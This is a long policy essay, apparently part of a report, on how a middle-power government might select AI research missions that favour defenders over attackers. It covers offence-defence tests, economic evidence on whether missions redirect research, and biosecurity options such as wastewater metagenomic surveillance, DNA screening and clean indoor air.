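4. Does the advantage survive wide diffusion?

Who can use an application depends partly on the mission's own rules. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, distinguishes three approaches: promoting access, managing it, and denying it by default. The list of likely users should also include people who might steal the technology. Jason Matheny, one of the officials who advised closing DEEP VZN, directed IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency, from 2015 to 2018. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), he suggested assuming at least a 10% chance that somebody will steal even a classified technology.

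The risk of theft can rule out a mission. Suppose a secret tool is worth £100m to defenders, and a theft would wipe out this benefit and cause further damage. With a 10% chance of theft, the expected benefit is £90m. If the further damage would exceed £900m, the country is better off without the tool.

The test should compare what an attacker could do with the application to what the attacker can already do. A mission that repeats public knowledge adds little danger. If no plausible attacker gains anything that matters, the application favours defenders and the test can stop there.

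For applications that help attackers, the next step is to compare speeds. Matheny extended the Heilmeier questions, a standard list for research proposals that covers aims, costs and risks but not how an adversary would respond. He asked how long a major rival state would need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it. He asked for a separate estimate for a terrorist group with the resources Al Qaeda had in the 2000s.

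The two estimates can lead to different verdicts on a mission. A rival state might need six months, a terrorist group ten years, and the country's hospitals three years to install the defence. The state would then have a head start of two and a half years, while the hospitals would be ready seven years before the terrorists. The mission would be good against terrorism but poor against that state.

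The question about diffusion guards against assuming that the work will stay secret. Matheny asked whether the developers would regret their work if it were leaked, stolen or copied, and what advantage whoever had it first would keep. In the example with 10 flaws, whether they would regret it depends on whether each side already finds more than a third of the flaws.

A bad answer need not end a proposal, and Matheny's remaining questions suggest ways to change it. He asked whether researchers can develop the defence before or alongside the offensive capability, and whether they can make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce. He also asked how foreign intelligence services might misread the programme and how its managers could reduce that risk, which is Jervis's problem of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. Finally, he asked which "red team" exercises, in which outsiders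 play the adversary, would help to answer the other questions.

### Five candidates

Flood forecasting is the easiest application to judge, and it favours defenders. Forecasters, emergency services and householders can all use a better forecast, and predicting a storm does not change its course. A saboteur might learn when emergency crews will be busy, but ordinary weather forecasts already give much of that information. A government can usually publish the results, but it should withhold detailed maps of how particular dams would fail, because they would help an attacker choose a target.

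Grid fault detection, in which software reads sensors on transformers and power lines to spot failing parts, also favours defenders. Age and weather cause faults even when nobody intends harm, and the grid operator can send an engineer as soon as a warning arrives. An attacker would gain little from the general method. Live readings from a particular grid would be more useful to an attacker because they would show which part is closest to breaking. The operator can therefore share the method but should protect these readings.

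Pathogen attribution means working out whether somebody engineered a pathogen and, if so, where. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange judges that attribution clearly favours defence. An attacker who expects investigators to trace a pathogen to its source has more reason to hold back, and he sees no offensive advantage in attribution tools.

Attribution tools, which trace pathogens to their source, pass the test if access to them is restricted. Somebody with a copy of the tool could keep altering a design until the tool could no longer trace it. The government should therefore announce that it can trace pathogens, but let only vetted laboratories run the system. Even then, attribution does little to deter people who want the world to know what they did.

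Protein design fails the test as a general mission. Moulange calls it neutral because scientists can use it to design proteins that worsen a disease about as easily as proteins that block one. Moulange thinks neutral tools are not enough in biology, where attackers already have most of the advantages. Similarly, if attackers and defenders each start out finding two flaws out of ten, an equal improvement leaves defenders worse off.

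A narrower version could pass the test because it would not give attackers and defenders the same tool. A government might pay a secure laboratory to design antiviral proteins against one family of viruses, then release the finished drug but not the design model. An attacker would gain much less from the drug than from the model. The country would still have to manufacture and distribute the drug.

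Reasonable people disagree most about software vulnerability discovery. The security expert Bruce Schneier expects tools to become good enough for defenders to find and repair every flaw in a given program, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019). Some practical evidence supports his view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, mentions reports that Google's Big Sleep agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025.

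Pessimists doubt that defenders will be ready in time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many organisations struggle with even basic security, and that attackers need only one weakness. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that if AI speeds up AI research, offensive capabilities could arrive before the defences against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss an older argument from Eric Rescorla that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If so, each repair does little to reduce the attackers' own stock of flaws.

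People disagree about this partly because they have different software in mind. In a popular web browser that updates itself, defenders may soon find and repair most flaws. In an old hospital scanner that nobody maintains, a newly discovered flaw could go unrepaired for years. A mission therefore probably favours defenders if it gives named defenders the tool first and pays for the repairs, but probably doesn't if it only publishes a general tool for finding flaws.

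A safer way to pursue the same goal is to translate programs into a language that prevents many common memory errors. Bengio and colleagues describe TRACTOR, a project of the U.S. defence research agency DARPA that does this by translating C into Rust. A translator removes whole classes of flaws without giving its users a list of ways to break in. Both missions would be labelled "cyber", but the translator is much less useful to an attacker.

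### Research that backfires and uses nobody foresees

Bengio and colleagues warn that well-intentioned research for resilience may "inadvertently exacerbate risks". They give the example of flaw-finding tools, and cite a study suggesting that biology already favours offence and that AI may increase that advantage. They also give a less obvious example, which is that AI that helps a government understand large flows of data could also help it watch and control its citizens.

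This last example shows a weakness in any test that treats the government as the defender. A system that detects outbreaks from people's movements and purchases might pass easily if officials consider only how foreign enemies and criminals could use it, but fail if they also consider what a future government could do with it. Officials therefore have to count the state that pays for the mission among the possible users.

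The warning is convincing for protein design and flaw-finding, but much less so for flood forecasts. Refusing to fund anything with a possible harmful use would also have a downside, because attackers may develop the same capability anyway. A better response is to change what a mission produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise proposes tilting the balance towards safety, often by developing AI systems specialised for defence.

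A more basic problem is that planners may be unable to foresee how an application will be used. Garfinkel and Dafoe admit that forecasts of the offence-defence balance often fail. Before the First World War, most analysts did not see how much machine guns and barbed wire favoured defence, even though both already existed. Moulange, who recommends Matheny's questions, calls the objection that central planning is difficult "very reasonable" and then sets it aside.

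Garfinkel and Dafoe think the effects of a new kind of weapon are harder to foresee than those of a tool that lets people do more of something they already do. A new weapon calls for new tactics, which both sides discover by trial and error. Officials can therefore be fairly confident when predicting the effects of a faster way to find software flaws, but they should be much less confident about a model that does something no one has done before.

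The test can also be useful without being very accurate. Take 20 proposals, half of which would help attackers more than defenders. Officials who fund ten at random will pick five harmful ones on average. A panel that judges each proposal correctly 70% of the time will also fund ten on average, but only three will be harmful. Three would still be too many if any of them could help somebody start a pandemic, so proposals with that kind of risk need stronger evidence before they pass.

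Officials can reduce the errors by repeating the test when a prototype works and again before any release, because by then they will know more about what the tool does. The people who built it should not run these later checks. Matheny observed that teams have little motivation to break something they have spent time and money on, and he wanted testers who would sincerely try to break it and were not friends with the programme's manager. The United States already has independent research centres that evaluate whether such programmes work, but he said agencies do not typically ask them to act as adversaries. A mission can set aside money for this adversarial testing from the start.

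## Evidence on whether missions redirect research

A mission designed to favour defenders can still fail because nobody builds the defence. It has to get people to work on defence instead of something else, or to start sooner than they would have. Economists have studied whether public money does this, mostly in American programmes and mostly in medicine and engineering.

Findings on missions look contradictory unless one separates three outcomes: whether a mission reaches its goal, whether it changes what researchers work on, and whether it raises economic growth. Apollo put people on the Moon, but that alone does not show that it made the United States richer or permanently moved its engineers into space work. A vaccine mission could draw hundreds of virologists into a neglected field without producing a vaccine, or it could produce one by funding the few teams already working on it, with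 hardly any change in what researchers study.

A defensive mission has to reach its goal, and redirecting researchers is usually a step toward that. Growth is a welcome side effect.

### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

The most direct evidence comes from the U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists commonly propose their own ideas to the NIH, but it also issues targeted calls, each of which sets aside roughly $2m to $3m for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics.

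The calls are a reasonable proxy for a small mission. NIH staff told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants. Members of Congress also press for particular topics, though staff tend to broaden these requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress requested research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a wider call for countermeasures against drug-resistant bacteria and emerging viruses.

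Myers needed a measure of how far each call would take a scientist from earlier work. He used an algorithm that scores how closely two biomedical documents are related. It gives each topic in a document a weight, which rises the more often the document mentions the topic and falls if the topic is common everywhere. The similarity of documents a and b is then a sum over all topics:

similarity(a, b) = Σ (weight of the topic in a) × (weight of the topic in b)

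Each weight includes a factor of 1/√f, where f is the topic's frequency across all documents. Multiplying two weights for the same topic gives a factor of 1/f, so rare topics dominate the score. If "virus" is 100 times as common as "dengue", a shared interest in dengue counts 100 times as much as a shared interest in viruses, other things being equal.

He compared the text of each call with the earlier publications of about 140,000 scientists who could have applied. On average, 77 of them, about one in 1,800, applied to each call.

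Those applicants were overwhelmingly people who were already close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the published article, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Money also attracted applicants, but much less strongly. Across several versions of Myers's analysis, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of spread) in similarity raised the chance of applying by three to nine times as much as the same increase in money.

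Comparing the two effects in the article's online appendix, Myers estimates that scientists value a project one standard deviation closer to their earlier work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. Redirecting them even a small distance would therefore take a lot of money. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, one standard deviation is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys and moving on to a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, in the same species.

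In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (October 2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4m to change topic by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. At that price, $100m would move 25 scientists by 30% each. The estimate predates the final article, so it is only a rough guide.

The cost of redirecting researchers depends heavily on whom a mission tries to recruit, and it is far lower for people who already work on closely related problems. A mission on detecting engineered pathogens would do better to look for scientists who already compare genomes than to offer larger grants to everyone in biology. Redirection may also cost less outside medicine, because single pieces of biomedical laboratory equipment routinely cost over $100,000, whereas somebody who studies software flaws mainly needs a computer. Researchers in both fields would still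 have to give up some expertise.

### Whether the change lasts

Scientists who win a targeted grant change what they publish. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call.

Both effects faded after four to five years. That may be long enough for a mission to deliver a single product, such as a tool that translates old software into a safer language. But outbreak surveillance requires a country to keep experienced people for decades, so the budget for such a mission should include permanent posts or repeated funding from the start.

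Scientists may also change how they describe their work more than the problems they study. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares health research funded by the European Union's Framework Programmes and by NIH programme grants. It reports that large programmes clearly reshaped the projects that funders supported but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers, so part of the apparent redirection was in the proposals. To judge whether a mission has changed research, officials should compare scientists' papers before and after the grant, because project descriptions will overstate the mission's effect.

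In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Stein and five co-authors found that the impact of researchers' new work tends to fall the further it moves from their earlier work. So even if a mission does draw in experts from distant fields, it could pay heavily for them and get weaker research.

Myers is more hopeful, finding that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them. The two results are compatible, since most scientists who answer a targeted call have not moved far from their previous research. But the advantage of targeted grants is uncertain. In one check, Myers measured the standing of the journals in which scientists later published. Depending on the statistical controls, winning a targeted grant raised this measure by 5% to 18%, and winning an ordinary grant raised it by 6% to 8%. In the strictest comparisons, the two effects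 were almost the same. It is safer to assume only that targeting does not make grants less productive.

### When redirection became permanent

The Second World War shows that a government can change the direction of research for decades. From 1940 to 1945, the U.S. Office of Scientific Research and Development placed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9bn in 2022 prices, with companies and universities. Before then, the federal government had funded very little outside research, apart from agriculture. At the height of the war, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

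In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all these contracts and matched them to patents. They studied clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They measured how much each cluster's patenting in the 1940s depended on the wartime office, then compared clusters from 1930 to 1970.

Before the war, the clusters that later received the most money grew at the same pace as the others. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than those that had received nothing. Middlesex, the centre of radar research, is an extreme case. Its electronics patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and fell back soon afterwards, but by 1960 they were at ten times the pre-war level.

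Gross and Sampat also examined why the effect lasted after the wartime funding ended. The best explanation they found is that companies moved in, new ones started up, and inventors in each place learned from one another. The wartime inventors and their employers did not account for the lasting effect, and neither did patents that built directly on the wartime inventions. Later federal funding helped, but the growth did not depend on it. American invention as a whole shifted permanently toward electronics and communications.

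Gross and Sampat find that American and foreign patenting in the funded technologies diverged sharply after the war, which is some evidence that electronics would not have taken off anyway. But the war had also wrecked laboratories in several rival countries, which could have widened the gap. The parallel growth before 1940 is stronger evidence, because it makes it less likely that officials simply picked places that were already pulling ahead.

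Scale probably explains much of the large contrast with the NIH. A $3m call adds a few projects to a field but leaves the field's jobs, journals and companies unchanged. The wartime office created central laboratories that drew scientists from across the country. Some of them stayed, and companies followed them. If scale is the explanation, several small grants spread around the country would not have the same effect as one laboratory with the same total cost. But concentration also left some regions behind, and Senator Harley Kilgore complained at the time that the money was going to big business and a handful of universities.

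Much of the research the office supported was protective, including work on influenza vaccines, malaria treatments and mass-produced penicillin. It also supported early work on nuclear fission, which led to the atomic bomb. A programme that redirects research this powerfully needs a good way to assess what it is speeding up.

### Growth and the space race

Ministers who call for a new "moonshot" often have economic growth in mind. During the original moonshot, the budget of NASA, the American space agency, rose from about $7bn in 1961 to $51bn in 1966 (both in 2021 prices), when it made up 4.4% of the federal budget. At the peak, more than 400,000 people worked on the space race.

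It is hard to tell how much growth this caused, because NASA hired companies that were already good at what it needed, and those companies might have grown anyway. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) gets around this problem by using declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to identify what getting into space required, regardless of what American companies were good at. It then searches American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already worked on those things, and compares how these industries and others grew between 1947 and 1992.

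The industries with a head start in space technology received more NASA money, and their employment, capital and output grew by roughly 35% to 50% relative to other industries. Neither other industries in the same county nor neighbouring counties benefited. The space companies became larger without becoming much more productive, and the results were no better in the late 1980s than in the 1960s. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output, which Florida State University, Kantor's employer, compares with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general.

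Kantor and Whalley (2023) estimated $1.60 per dollar in a working-paper version, compared with 30 cents in the published article. They described the economic effects as "meaningful" in the draft and "only modest" in the article. They also warned in the draft that they had left out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, along with any benefits abroad or outside manufacturing. The 30 cents therefore measures the effect of contracts on manufacturing and could miss part of the space programme's effect on knowledge.

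In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said the spillovers were weak because the engineers combined existing ideas, and the programme "just sped up the development of those ideas". Although this is disappointing for growth, it is close to success for a defensive mission, because a vaccine or a software repair tool protects more people if it arrives three years sooner, even if it contains no new science. Whalley drew a similar lesson and advised judging a mission by the value of completing it.

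### Private money and longer horizons

Defence research has a better economic record in two studies that cover more than one programme. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) examined whether government research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. They followed industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and individual companies in France.

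Governments may fund industries that are already about to expand, so simply comparing industries that receive more and less funding would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in military research spending, which are less likely to reflect an industry's commercial prospects. In the 2019 version of the paper, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 5% to 6% more privately funded research in the same industry or company, and productivity also rose.

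Because the effect is a percentage increase in private research, public money brings in more where companies already spend more. If a government funds £100m of research in an industry where companies fund £400m, another £10m of public money would bring in £20m to £24m of private research. If the companies were funding only £20m, the same £10m would bring in about £1m. A mission on chips or network security could therefore attract far more private money than one on flood warnings, even if it were no more useful to the public.

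Moretti and colleagues also found that public research funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. A middle power's mission may therefore lead more people to work on a defence than it funds. But their results concern the amount of research in an industry and provide little evidence about which kinds of research grow, so the extra private money could go to offensive products as easily as to defensive ones.

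The other favourable study, Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), uses 125 years of American data. In the abstract, reprinted in National Affairs' *Fiscal efficiency*, they conclude that military spending raises output for a long time because it shifts public money toward research. Public research unrelated to war also had lasting effects. National data can capture benefits that Kantor and Whalley's county comparisons leave out, but they cannot isolate the effect of any one mission. A treasury can therefore reasonably expect some long-run return from public research in general, but it has much less reason to promise one from a particular mission.

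### Mazzucato and her critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato is the best-known advocate of missions. In her model, the government sets the problem and researchers and companies compete to solve it. She credits the success of the space race to NASA's skill at coordinating research and to a shared purpose that made scientists work harder. Using American data from 1947 to 2018, she and Matteo Deleidi estimated that spending on military research raises output more than ordinary public spending does.

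In their draft, Kantor and Whalley cite early scepticism about the space programme. The economic historian Robert Fogel doubted in 1966 that mission research would yield much of commercial use, and surveys of space scientists shortly after the Moon landings suggested that NASA had mostly advanced technology in small steps.

Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and other present-day critics argue more broadly that officials rarely know enough to choose the right technology, that companies that benefit from a programme will lobby to keep it going, and that supporters of missions seldom consider what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. They also think the Moon landing is a poor model for social problems, which have no agreed end point.

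Mazzucato partly answers the complaint about knowledge by insisting that missions leave solutions open. The concern about lobbying is harder to dismiss, as the involvement of manufacturers in K-Moonshot suggests. The critics' point about alternatives is the strongest, because none of the economic studies above compares a mission with the best other use of its budget. Kantor and Whalley come closest, and the mission they studied compares unfavourably with ordinary government spending.

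These objections apply unevenly to defence. Officials need a good reason to think they can do better than a competitive market, but there is little profit in protecting people from a flood that may never come. Myers observes that scientists compete for priority and prestige, which may not lead them to the problems society cares about. A narrow technical goal, such as an antiviral against one family of viruses, also resembles a Moon landing much more than "healthier ageing" does.

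Evidence from recent missions cannot yet settle the argument, because it is too early to say whether they have reached their goals. The European Union launched five missions in 2021, with targets for 2030, and most goals of Japan's Moonshot programme run to 2050. Their managers can already report how they spent the money and who took part.

### What carries over to an AI mission in a middle power

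The programmes with the best evidence had advantages that a ministry in London or Seoul will mostly lack.

| Programme | Money | Pressure to deliver | Customer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American wartime research | Over $9bn in total, in 2022 prices | World war | Armed forces |
| Space race | $51bn in NASA's peak year, in 2021 prices | Race with the Soviet Union | NASA |
| NIH targeted call | $2m to $3m | Ordinary competition for grants | None assured |
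| Defensive AI mission in a middle power | Often tens or hundreds of millions | Weak between disasters | Often many hospitals, utilities and councils |

Britain cannot match Apollo's scale. NASA received over 0.7% of American national income in the mid-1960s. The same share of Britain's national income of about £3tn would be about £21bn a year. The £621m that the Treasury itemised in October 2026 is about 3% of that.

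The wartime office's contracts cost between $1.5bn and $2bn a year in today's money, which a country like Britain or South Korea could afford. Such a country could not easily copy the office's effect on research, which was so large partly because researchers had few other sources of public money. A new AI mission has to compete with large existing grants and with the salaries that technology companies pay. A middle power could still achieve a similar effect in a small field, where one well-funded laboratory might employ a large share of the specialists.

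Wartime urgency made scientists willing to drop their own projects. A ministry cannot create that urgency, but a pandemic or a major network attack may produce some of it for a year or two afterwards. A government that had already designed a mission could then recruit people who would have refused earlier.

The lack of a single buyer matters most for defences that thousands of organisations have to install. NASA's contractors knew who would pay for a working rocket, but the maker of a tool that repairs hospital software has to persuade each hospital separately. The state can partly make up for this by promising to buy the result. The American experience applies better in fields where the state is already nearly the only customer, such as national vaccine stockpiles and public weather services.

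A smaller country also has fewer scientists to recruit. If it had a tenth as many biomedical scientists as Myers studied, and they responded at the same rate, a targeted call would attract about eight applicants instead of 77, and some of the eight would be weak. The country could define the topic more broadly, open the call to foreign teams, or choose a problem in which it already has unusually many experts. The last option fits the evidence best, because closeness to a scientist's existing work matters much more than money.

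AI research agents, which carry out research tasks with little supervision, might make it easier for scientists to change fields, but nobody appears to have published a study of this. They could plausibly help by summarising unfamiliar literature or writing code that a newcomer would take months to learn to write. They would help less if a laboratory has the wrong equipment or a scientist prefers the old subject. A mission could test the effect at little cost by giving agents to a random half of its grant winners and comparing how far each group's papers move from their earlier work.

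## Selecting biosecurity missions

Biological attacks are hard to defend against because pathogens, unlike vaccines, copy themselves. In *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), Casey Aveggio and three colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe five asymmetries between people who want to cause an outbreak and those who have to stop it. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), a summary of their work, four favour attackers and the fifth only "barely" favours defenders.

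| Asymmetry | Favours | Reason | What it implies for a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Attackers | A pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to design, test, make and deliver a vaccine | Detect outbreaks sooner, and install defences beforehand |
| Cost | Attackers | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and protecting the public costs billions | Prefer defences that are cheap per person or useful in ordinary years |
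| Range of threats | Attackers | Attackers choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, while defenders must prepare for all of them | Prefer defences that work against many pathogens |
| Tolerance for failure | Attackers | Attackers can try again, but a single success could start a pandemic | Fund several layers of defence, and discourage attempts |
| Access to knowledge and materials | Defenders | Defenders have more money and laboratories, and can mostly work in the open | Give vetted defenders the best tools first |

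Layering safeguards helps a great deal against repeated attempts. If one safeguard stops 90% of attempts, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. A second, independent safeguard that also stops 90% would cut this to about 5%. Real safeguards often share weaknesses, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

Natural outbreaks also spread faster than anyone can vaccinate, and nobody knows which pathogen will cause the next one. Early detection and clean air are therefore worth paying for even if no attack ever comes. But the defenders' one advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely available.

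### Metagenomic surveillance

Most disease surveillance tests for specific pathogens. A PCR test can detect a known virus, but it will miss one that nobody thought to test for. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (2026) contrasts such tests with metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. A laboratory breaks the DNA and RNA into short fragments and reads them. Analysts can then identify known pathogens and investigate the fragments they do not recognise, as Grimm explains in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. Falling costs have now made routine metagenomic sequencing feasible.

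The largest public dataset of this kind comes from CASPER, an American network that sequences wastewater. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites covering 13 million people. Levels of the COVID-19 virus, influenza A and RSV (a common respiratory virus) followed trends in clinical data and targeted tests. This is good evidence that the method can track familiar viruses, but it is harder to show whether it would detect an unfamiliar one early.

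One difficulty is that little of the genetic material in sewage comes from viruses that infect people. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study in which researchers could match fewer than 0.6% of fragments to viruses, even after removing solids and bacteria. Most of the viruses that laboratories find in sewage infect bacteria or plants.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a way to estimate how much sequencing an early warning needs. In SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe*, the central quantity is RA(1%), the fraction of all fragments that come from a pathogen when 1% of people are infected. If that fraction rises in proportion to infections, then:

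expected fragments = total fragments read × RA(1%) × (percentage of people infected)

For a hypothetical virus with an RA(1%) of one in ten million, a billion sequenced fragments would include about 100 from the virus when 1% of people are infected, and ten when 0.1% are. If analysts need ten fragments to recognise the virus, they will detect the outbreak at 0.1%. Ten times as much sequencing would let them detect it at 0.01%, which is 3.3 doublings earlier, or about ten days if infections double every three days. Officials can compare the cost of the extra sequencing with the cost of adding more cities.

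AI could help most with the analysis, which still depends on scarce experts. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 100 tasks based on real surveillance work. The agents received raw data and had to choose the right analysis themselves. Of 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the best correctly answered 50.2% of the tasks it attempted. Accuracy averaged only 20% on anomaly detection, the task of spotting something unexpected without knowing what to look for. Agents often dismissed a rare but dangerous organism as background.

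The test dates from July 2026, and newer models will probably do better. But anomaly detection was among the hardest tasks for nearly every combination, and detecting a new pathogen would depend on it. A surveillance mission should therefore test anomaly detection separately rather than rely on an overall score.

Smaller tools can narrow the search. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Evo 2, an openly available DNA model. The best version scored 0.977 at recognising antibiotic-resistance genes, which means it would rank a randomly chosen resistance gene above a randomly chosen other gene about 98% of the time. A simpler version scored 0.833 on genes that help bacteria cause disease.

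Half the genes in the resistance test were real targets, but in sewage the targets are rare. If one fragment in 10,000 is dangerous, a tool that catches 95% of dangerous fragments and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 95 correct alerts and 50,000 false ones in every million fragments. False alarms, often caused by naturally occurring microbes, undermined trust in BioWatch, the American programme for detecting biological attacks on cities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). A mission's budget therefore has to cover laboratories that can confirm an alert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also recommends using AI alerts to complement laboratory tests and expert judgement.

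Pathogen surveillance does little to help attackers, because detecting a pathogen does not make it more dangerous. Operators should still avoid disclosing what their network tends to miss. Tools that predict which mutations will help a virus evade immunity need a separate assessment. The review lists one of them, EVEscape, as an aid to early warning, but such predictions are more open to misuse than a count of viruses in sewage.

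### Tracing engineered organisms

Genetic engineers can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their training, habits and resources influence which one they choose. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* calls the pattern of these choices a "methodological signature". Software can learn the signatures of known laboratories and estimate which of them made a new piece of DNA.

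Accuracy rose quickly at first. A 2018 system identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reported 70% accuracy with more than 1,300 laboratories to choose from, when a random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) reported 76% accuracy from matching stretches of DNA directly, with the right laboratory among the top ten candidates 85% of the time.

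These tests used plasmids (small rings of DNA) that laboratories had openly deposited in a shared collection, but an attacker may never have deposited anything. A method that is wrong about a quarter of the time is also far too weak on its own to justify accusing another government, though it could help investigators decide where to look first. Alley and colleagues therefore added a way to weigh a prediction against other evidence. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) points out that investigators struggled to establish the origins of the 2001 anthrax letters, Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak and COVID-19, which shows the need for better methods.

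AI-written DNA allows a different approach, because the developer can mark it in advance. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) made two DNA models leave a statistical pattern in their output. Anyone with the key can look for the pattern without knowing where the AI-written part begins. The detector found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after the researchers changed, added or removed one letter. It still found all or nearly all of them when random edits affected up to 2% of letters.

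Surviving random edits is a much easier test than surviving a person's attempt to remove the watermark, and Provatas and colleagues do not claim that their key is secure against attack. The watermark also works only if the developer uses it. It would probably be most useful for tracing accidents and clearing laboratories not involved in an outbreak.

Moulange's case for attribution rests on deterrence, which works only if investigators can prove their findings to a legal standard. A mission should therefore pay for forensic laboratories and legal expertise as well as better software. The main spillover risk is that somebody will use the tracing software to disguise a design, but restricting access to the software can limit this risk.

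### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening means comparing each order with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Several of the more than 50 experts who took part in the discussion behind the Federation of American Scientists' report saw screening as a particularly promising place to intervene, because it makes misuse harder to carry out and easier to detect.

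AI has made DNA screening more necessary, and could also improve it. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI tools could design dangerous proteins that existing screening might miss (Nabi, *Biodefense blind spot*). One response is to screen orders for what the DNA would do as well as what it resembles. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, a company developing such a system, is among the first users of Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted developers access to its biology model.

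OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* gives no detection rates for the system. A government interested in function-based screening could begin by paying for an independent comparison with current methods that also measures how many legitimate orders each one delays. It should publish the overall scores but keep the missed sequences confidential, because a list of them would be the most useful result to an attacker.

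When companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, coverage may matter more than accuracy, because an excellent screen at one company does little good if another sells without checking. Proposals from Harvard's Belfer Center would make screening universal in the United States, including for private orders, and would require suppliers to verify customers and report failed checks. A middle power cannot impose rules on foreign suppliers, but it can follow the example of the U.S. National Institutes of Health and attach conditions to its research grants on how recipients buy synthetic DNA. This costs little and gives suppliers abroad a commercial reason to screen.

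### Protective equipment and clean indoor air

Good masks, air filters and disinfection work even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading, and they can be in place before an outbreak starts. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If masks and cleaner air halve transmission, the tenth round has about 58 new cases.

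Cleaner air in places such as classrooms has almost no spillover to attackers. By that measure, it is a better choice than any of the more sophisticated technologies.

It is hard to find much for AI to do in a clean-air mission. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up work on respiratory protection and clean-air technology, but reports no results. AI might help engineers design lighter masks or run ventilation more cheaply, but most of the cost will come from buying and installing equipment. A government could fund a small AI project on these problems and pay for the filters from its health and building budgets. It would be a mistake to reject clean air as a biosecurity mission just because it needs little AI.

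### AI-designed vaccines and treatments

Many treatments work by attaching to a target, such as the part of a virus that lets it enter human cells. A protein-design model proposes molecules that should attach to the target, and a laboratory then makes and tests them. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Designing a protein that binds to its target is an important but early step in developing a drug.

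Faster design shortens only one part of vaccine development. If a vaccine takes 300 days and design accounts for 30 of them, cutting design to three days shortens the total by 9%. Trials and manufacturing take most of the rest, and commercial interest can disappear even when the science goes well. Moulange cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine before essentially shelving it in favour of one for shingles.

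Moulange objects mainly to neutral tools in general. A better protein-design model improves both vaccines and pathogens, but attackers keep their advantages in speed, cost and tolerance for failure. He therefore thinks governments should prioritise tools that clearly favour defence.

Faster treatments still save lives, especially in natural epidemics, where there is no attacker to benefit. The balance between offence and defence may also change. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who finds it "conceivable" that technology could shift biology toward defence.

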